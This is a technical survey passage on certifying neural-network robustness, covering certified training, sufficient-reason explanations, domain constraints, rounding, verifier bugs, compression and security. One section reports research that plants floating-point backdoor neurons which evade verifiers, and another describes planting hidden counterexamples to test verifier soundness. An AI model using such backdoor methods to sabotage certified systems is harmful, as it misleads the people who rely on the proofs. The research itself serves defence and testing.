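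Both errors show up in trained networks. De Palma explains that adversarially trained networks keep more of their ordinary accuracy and resist attacks well, but verifiers can't certify them in a reasonable time. Certified training makes proofs easier, in part because it can reduce the number of unstable neurons, but it lowers accuracy more. Surprisingly, interval bounds, which are the loosest, work best for training. De Palma attributes this to the loss they produce, which changes more smoothly with the network's weights and is therefore easier to minimise.

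The most successful methods for certifying l-infinity robustness in ReLU networks mix the two losses:

(1 − α) × loss under attack + α × loss from interval bounds.

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives training on interval bounds alone. With α = 0.5, the loss in the example is 1.53. The mixture can be above or below the worst loss, but later proofs are still sound because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

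In 2026, two papers added a second network as a teacher. De Palma first trains a network against attacks, then trains another to match its internal features while keeping the interval bounds tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, by Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, trains the new network to match the teacher's class probabilities instead. Under the same conditions, this gave certified accuracy up to 5.4 percentage points higher than matching features did. The teacher doesn't need to be provably robust, since the verifier checks only the new network.

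### Certified training as a defence against attacks

Most researchers assume that certified training gains proofs at the expense of attacked accuracy. De Palma and colleagues tested whether it could improve attacked accuracy as well. The table gives some of their results for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, as averages over five runs. Each cell shows the accuracy under AutoAttack, then the certified accuracy from interval bounds:

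| Training method | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds only | 29.4% / 29.0% | 21.7% / 21.6% | 16.7% / 16.6% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.1% / 0% | 21.1% / 0% | 15.1% / 0% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.3% / 0% | 18.2% / 0% | 11.5% / 0% |
| FGSM with added noise | 37.8% / 0% | 7.1% / 0% | 0.2% / 0% |

At 8/255, training against ten-step PGD gives much higher accuracy under attack than training on interval bounds. At 24/255, training on interval bounds does better, even though it never uses an attack. De Palma and colleagues also report higher accuracy for interval bounds at 16/255, but the difference is only 0.6 points and the confidence intervals overlap.

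PGD training may have produced some robust decisions despite the zeros in the table. Interval bounds are the loosest of the common methods, and a stronger verifier might prove some of these decisions robust. From the table alone, the true robust accuracy at 8/255 could be anywhere from 0 to 40.1 percent for the ten-step PGD network, and is between 29.0 and 29.4 percent for the network trained on bounds. The second network is the better choice for someone who needs a guaranteed minimum, although the first is probably more robust.

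The gains at 24/255 are also less impressive than they look, since always predicting the same class would score 10 percent. On CIFAR-100, the advantage disappears. At 24/255, training on interval bounds gives 3.8 percent accuracy under attack, compared with 6.2 percent for training with ten-step PGD.

Mixed losses were more useful for preventing catastrophic overfitting. Adding interval bounds to one-step attacks, which take little compute, prevented this overfitting on CIFAR-10, and one such mixture beat five-step PGD at all three distances in the table. Deeper networks were harder to train this way. In an 18-layer network, the loss from interval bounds started out more than ten billion times as large as in the seven-layer one. Certified training therefore seems worth trying as a defence against attacks for shallow networks and easy data, but De Palma and colleagues stress that it is severely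 limited on harder datasets.

### A score for many inputs and a reason for one

Attacked and certified accuracy measure a classifier's performance across a test set, so neither can show whether its decision about a particular person is robust. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) distinguishes between certifying a model after training and producing a certificate for each prediction during use. The second kind of certification could show whether an individual decision is robust.

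A sufficient reason also concerns one decision, but it lets some features change freely and fixes the others. The pregnancy example showed that neither this guarantee nor ε-robustness implies the other when distance is the number of changed features. The same is true for l-infinity distance. For example, two classifiers both correctly return "yes" for the earlier image of 100 pixels, all at brightness 0.5. One is the earlier classifier, which requires a total brightness of at least 45, and the other requires only that the first pixel is at least 0.5.

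| Classifier | Certified accuracy at l-infinity distance 0.05, if every test image is like this one | Pixels in a sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Total of at least 45 | 100% | 90 |
| First pixel at least 0.5 | 0% | 1 |

The second classifier scores 0 percent because the slightest darkening of the first pixel reverses its decision. So a classifier can have high certified accuracy without having short sufficient reasons, and vice versa.

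A distance-restricted sufficient reason is empty exactly when the decision is ε-robust. The true robust accuracy is therefore the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and whose distance-restricted reason is empty.

Attacks can also help to compute these reasons. FAME, a tool by Boumazouza and colleagues, first frees the features that its bounds allow, then runs an attack for each feature that is still fixed. The attack may change that feature together with those already free. If it reverses the decision, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the feature remains undecided until an exact verifier checks it. Suppose the bounds free 500 of 784 pixels and attacks show that 250 of the other 284 must stay fixed. Further checks could then remove at most 34 pixels from the explanation. Proof and attacks thus bound the explanation's size from opposite sides, as they do with accuracy.

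### Explanation length after adversarial training

If adversarial training makes more decisions ε-robust, it should also make more restricted reasons empty. It is less obvious what happens to the others. Wu and colleagues compared two fully connected networks for handwritten digits, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They used VeriX+ with ε = 0.05 and left ε-robust decisions out of the average lengths. For images that the networks classified correctly, they found:

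| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 93.76% | 92.85% |
| Correct decisions that are ε-robust | 4% | 52.3% |
| Average explanation, other correct decisions | 177 pixels | 128 pixels |
| Average explanation, correct decisions on attacked images | 466 pixels | 299 pixels |

The explanations in the third row are 28 percent shorter after adversarial training. That figure probably understates the effect, because the averages omit the most robust half of the adversarially trained network's decisions and a much smaller share of the other network's. If we count each ε-robust decision as having an explanation of zero pixels, the averages become about 170 and 61 pixels, a reduction of 64 percent. Comparing the two networks on the same images would be better.

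Adversarial training may shorten explanations by leaving more room for change before the decision flips. Wu and colleagues suggest instead that the trained network learns which pixels are important and needs to use fewer of them, but the lengths alone don't support this. For the classifier that adds up 100 brightnesses, when each pixel may change by up to 0.2, lowering the threshold from 45 to 40 shrinks the sufficient reasons for the uniform grey image from 75 pixels to 50. The classifier still gives every pixel the same weight, and the reasons are shorter only because the total is further from the threshold.

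The experiment also covers only one pair of small networks and one value of ε. It doesn't show whether adversarial training shortens sufficient reasons that hold at any distance. There is no strong reason to expect it to, because training against changes of a few percent doesn't directly prepare a network for pixels that switch from black to white.

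## What a certificate assumes about inputs, arithmetic and the deployed model

A correct proof can still fail to guarantee that a deployed classifier's decision is robust. It may cover the wrong inputs or the wrong changes to them, assume exact arithmetic when the computer rounds, or apply to a slightly different network from the one deployed.

### Inputs that cannot occur

Most proofs assume each feature can vary independently, but real features often constrain each other. For example, a classifier may have a separate yes-or-no feature for each month, but a date can't fall in both March and April. When a proof must also cover impossible combinations, explanations get longer, and some of the reversals that limit a decision's robustness occur only at inputs that could never exist.

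In *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints*, Gorji and Rubin (2022) propose replacing the formula for the decision with "constraint implies decision". The new formula is true on every input that gets the decision and on every impossible input, so an impossible input can't serve as a counterexample. The usual methods for finding sufficient reasons then work unchanged.

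Take the pregnancy classifier, and suppose that the urine test is never positive when the blood test is negative. "Constraint implies yes" is true if an input breaks the constraint or if the classifier returns "yes":

(U ∧ ¬B) ∨ S ∨ (B ∧ U) = S ∨ U.

Patient 1's sufficient reasons change from {S} and {B, U} to {S} and {U}, because a positive urine test now implies a positive blood test. Joining the constraint and the decision with "and" instead treats impossible inputs as "no" and lengthens the reasons to {B, S} and {B, U}.

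A constraint can also raise the robustness of a decision. If the blood and urine tests always agreed, neither could change alone, so a patient with positive blood and urine tests and a negative scan would have a robustness of 2 instead of 1. Izza and Marques-Silva define this version of ε-robustness, which requires the decision to stay the same only on possible inputs within ε of the original. They observe that tools based on automated reasoning treat every input as possible.

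Gorji and Rubin prove that taking constraints into account never makes the shortest reason longer. To see how much shorter it gets, they trained a decision tree on data about patients with head injuries. They compared the lengths for the 5,440 instances that had no reason with two features or fewer:

| Features in the shortest reason | Ignoring constraints | Using constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 56% |
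| 4 | 29% | 37% |
| 5 | 44% | 7% |

The average fell from about 4.2 features to 3.5. But these instances were only 5 percent of the 109,120 in the comparison, and the rest already had very short reasons, so the overall gain on this tree was small.

Constraints can also produce reasons that are valid but beside the point. In another of their examples, a classifier recognises wins for player X in noughts and crosses. X has filled the top row, yet one sufficient reason leaves out that row and states only that three particular squares are blank and O holds a corner. O cannot have won in that position, and the board isn't full, so if the game is over, X must have won.

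Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that constraints between features can make the number of sufficient reasons grow exponentially. Suppose that a classifier returns the value of feature 21, which is positive exactly when at least ten of the other 20 features are. If all the features are positive, {21} is a sufficient reason, but so is each of the 184,756 sets of ten other features. Cooper and Amgoud discard a reason if another one covers the same possible inputs and more, which leaves only {21}.

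The filter makes the computation harder. Checking that a set is sufficient is coNP-complete, but checking that a sufficient set also passes the filter is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that...?" Cooper and Amgoud therefore propose a version that checks only the inputs in a dataset, which takes polynomial time but no longer gives a guarantee for all possible inputs. For example, a dataset might support "it feeds its young milk" as a reason for calling a mouse a mammal and "it lays eggs" as a reason for calling an eagle a non-mammal, but these reasons contradict each other for a platypus, which does both.

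A constraint is an assumption and may be wrong. If a laboratory error produces a positive urine test with a negative blood test and a negative scan, the classifier returns "no" even though the reason {U} implies "yes" under the constraint. A program can guard against this by checking every input and rejecting those that break the constraint. Without such a check, a proof that relies on the constraint gives little protection against errors and none against someone who deliberately submits impossible inputs.

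### Rotation, lighting and paraphrase

An l-infinity limit of 8/255 covers faint noise but almost no camera movement. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn black pixels white along sharp edges, an l-infinity distance of 1. Raising the brightness by a tenth of its range also exceeds the limit, although a person would barely notice.

One can instead describe such a change by a few parameters, like an angle or a distance, and try to prove that the decision stays the same over a range of their values. The simplest method finds the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes over that range, then gives the resulting box to an ordinary verifier. The box also contains images that no movement could produce, and the proof can fail because the classifier decides differently on one of them.

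Suppose an edge moves across two pixels, so that their brightnesses are t and 1 − t, and the classifier returns "yes" if their sum is at least 0.9. The sum is always 1, so the decision never changes. But the box for t between 0 and 1 lets the two brightnesses vary independently, so it contains (0, 0), where the classifier returns "no", and the proof fails. For t between 0.45 and 0.55, the lowest sum in the box is 0.9 and the proof succeeds. Ten ranges of this length cover the whole movement. With four parameters, such as shift, rotation, zoom and brightness, ten ranges for each would require 10,000 boxes.

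The 2026 verification competition included 100 queries of this kind, about a camera that moves or turns in a room. α,β-CROWN proved that the decision persists for 93 and found counterexamples for six. However, the movements Ladner and colleagues give as examples are a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera shakes far more, so these results are only a first step towards a useful guarantee.

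Another set of queries puts a second network in front of the classifier, which takes an image of a digit and a few numbers that control how far to slant it, and produces the slanted image. The verifier treats the two networks as one and varies only the control numbers. Six tools decided all 72 queries, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The proofs cover only images that the second network generates, so they don't apply to real slanted handwriting if it looks different.

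Paraphrases are harder because they have no obvious parameter to vary. For the competition's queries about sentences, the designers altered characters and words and used a language model to rephrase whole sentences. They converted every version into a list of 30 numbers and took the smallest box containing all the results.

α,β-CROWN decided all of these queries, but its answers don't translate directly into claims about language. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers the rewordings that the designers generated, but a new one may fall outside the box. To certify a decision against every paraphrase, one would first have to define what counts as a paraphrase.

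### Rounding

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that computes with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision, the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1, and so does using double precision. So the result depends on the number format and the order of the additions, and a graphics processor may change that order from one run to the next.

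Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack. They took a network that classifies handwritten digits with 98.11 percent accuracy and added neurons that compute sums like this one. When a sum differs from its value in the normal setting, the added neurons make the network return wrong classes. One altered network kept its accuracy in double precision but fell to 0.11 percent in single precision. Another, on the same graphics processor with the same software, was 98.11 percent accurate when it processed ten images at once and 0.11 percent accurate when it processed them one at a time.

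They then ran ten verifier configurations on 100 images. Every configuration certified decisions that a change of number format would reverse. For the three networks that react to the order of additions, all ten configurations detected the easiest backdoor, four detected the second, and none detected the hardest. The hardest never activated in the eight computing environments they tried, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it. The experiment shows that a certificate from these tools doesn't protect against a malicious supplier. It doesn't show that rounding often reverses certified decisions in ordinary networks, because these networks were deliberately sabotaged.

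The usual way to handle rounding error is to prove slightly more than necessary. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) bounds the rounding error, which is about 10⁻¹³ for its small networks in double precision, and then requires proofs to hold with a margin of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁶. A proof with a margin larger than the rounding error also holds for the program that actually runs.

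In principle, this also works against the planted neurons. The standard error bound for a sum holds for any order of additions and grows with the size of the terms. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision, the bound is about 4, so an analysis that included this error would have to allow for both 0 and 1 and could not certify the decision. But some robust decisions would also go unproved, and the verifier would have to be given the number format. Szász and colleagues likewise expect verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for certificates based on how fast a network's output can change.

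A more direct approach is to verify the program code itself, rounding included, which removes the gap between the mathematics and the program. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. With models of the mathematical functions from the CORE-MATH library, CBMC gave the most correct answers. It got 375 tasks right and 69 wrong, all of them false alarms, and gave no answer on the rest. ESBMC made no errors but answered only 131 tasks. PeSCo was the only tool that reported false properties as true, which it did ten times, while it correctly reported properties as true 21 times. These tools leave most tasks undecided.

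### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier may itself have bugs, which are hard to notice if nobody finds an adversarial example that refutes a false proof. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs but otherwise resist attacks. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that neither AutoAttack nor PGD with 1,000 random restarts could find, so any claim of robustness for these cases is false.

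| Verifier | False proofs | Planted cases it could process |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 |

The mistakes cluster in a few types of network, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. All the false proofs by α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT involved layers that average neighbouring values. Both tools rely on the same software library, which assumed that the averaged patches never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between verifiers is not necessarily independent confirmation. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown.

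Zhou and colleagues also recall that Marabou reported verifying every vision transformer query in the 2023 competition, a result that later proved unsound. This is another reason to doubt ACT's similar result in 2026.

In the main track of the 2026 competition, the three highest-ranked tools together gave one incorrect answer and about 8,950 that the organisers counted as correct. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 incorrect answers and nnenum had 58. The organisers also count a claimed violation without a valid counterexample as incorrect, so an incorrect answer isn't always a false proof. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 incorrect answers. On two sets of queries, its number of errors equals the number of real violations (17 and 8), so it probably detected the violations but failed to supply usable counterexamples.

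Rounding makes it hard to tell which tool is wrong when two disagree. In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware. When Kaulen and colleagues accepted near misses as counterexamples to allow for this, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and PyRAT lost a total of 51 proofs. But accepting near misses also changes the claim being tested, so one tool could correctly prove the original claim while another correctly refuted the changed one.

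Since 2026, a counterexample can overturn another tool's proof only if it violates the requirement with no tolerance when the organisers run it on a fixed version of the software. A tool whose counterexample falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001 is not penalised, but that counterexample doesn't count against other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since a borderline case may still depend on the details of the computation. The organisers also hope for checkable proofs, which would help with bugs. Some verifiers already produce them, but Zhou and colleagues point out that these methods are tied to particular verifiers.

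### Preprocessing and compression

Developers often compress a network before using it, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed network computes a different function, so certificates for the original don't automatically apply to it.

Compressing a network can invalidate its certificate. In the network with two hidden neurons, the margin for class A is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, and the decision at (1, 1) has a robustness of 1.25. If compression rounds the constant 0.5 down to 0, the decision at (1, 1) is still A, but its robustness falls to 1. A certificate for ε = 1.2 no longer holds after compression, because the margin at (1, −0.2) falls from 0.1 to −0.4.

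A certificate can still hold after compression if its proof leaves enough margin. Here, rounding lowers the margin by 0.5 everywhere, and for ε = 0.8 the lowest margin in the original network is 0.9. The compressed network therefore has a margin of at least 0.4, and the certificate for ε = 0.8 still holds. In general, if compression changes every class's score by at most δ throughout the region, any certificate whose proof guarantees a margin above 2δ also holds for the compressed network.

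The bound δ needs a proof, because comparing the two networks on test inputs is not enough. In a related example, Uddin and colleagues edited a small network to remove one of its behaviours. The behaviour was absent at all 40,401 points of a fine grid and at 300 random inputs, but a solver found an input where it persisted, in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points. They prove that no fixed procedure that only runs the network on finitely many inputs can rule out such bands.

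Preprocessing can cause the same kind of problem at the network's input. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before passing it to the network, and a verifier has certified the network alone for ε = 0.05. Changing a pixel from 0.549 to 0.551 changes what the network receives from 0.5 to 0.6, twice the certified limit. Other steps, such as averaging blocks of pixels, are harmless, because changing every original pixel by at most ε changes each average by at most ε. The safest course is to include the preprocessing in the function to be verified, just as the queries about slanted digits include the network that slants them.

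### Certified mistakes and excessive stability

As Darwiche's three white pixels showed, a certificate that a decision persists doesn't depend on the true class, so a wrong decision can be certified. Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only correct decisions, but a person who receives a certificate for a single decision usually doesn't know whether that decision is correct.

A correct decision can also be too stable. Suppose a fever begins at 38.0 °C and a patient's temperature is 37.9 °C. If the decision "no fever" is robust to changes of 0.2 degrees, the classifier must also return "no fever" at 38.05 °C, which is wrong. Whenever the true class changes within ε of an input, a classifier that is ε-robust at that input must be wrong somewhere in that region. Certified accuracy still counts the decision at 37.9 °C as a success.

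Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this problem with images of digits in 2020. They made small changes that altered the digit people saw but stayed within the distance for which a network was provably robust. The network kept its old answer, which was now wrong. This is an objection to large values of ε more than to certificates themselves. At 8/255, people can hardly see the changes to a photograph, so the true class should rarely change. A single ε for all features is harder to defend for tabular data, where a small change in one value can change the correct answer.

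### Does a certificate make a classifier secure?

Cullen and colleagues argued in 2025 that certified robustness does not yet imply security. One reason to agree is that an attacker may change the input by more than ε. For example, the linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 returns "yes" for (3, 4) with an l2 robustness of 4. If an attacker replaces the input with (−3, −4), the classifier returns "no" with a robustness of 6. Someone who judged inputs only by their certificates would trust the altered input more than the original. A small certified distance does not reveal an attack either, because unaltered inputs near the boundary also have small distances.

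A certificate for the received input can still rule out a successful attack if the attacker can have changed the input by at most ε. Distance is the same in both directions, so if the decision on the received input is ε-robust, the original would have been given the same class. Nobody needs to have seen the original. This reasoning works for a sensor whose error has a known maximum, but it works for a loan application only if someone checks the documents, because the applicant could otherwise invent any income.
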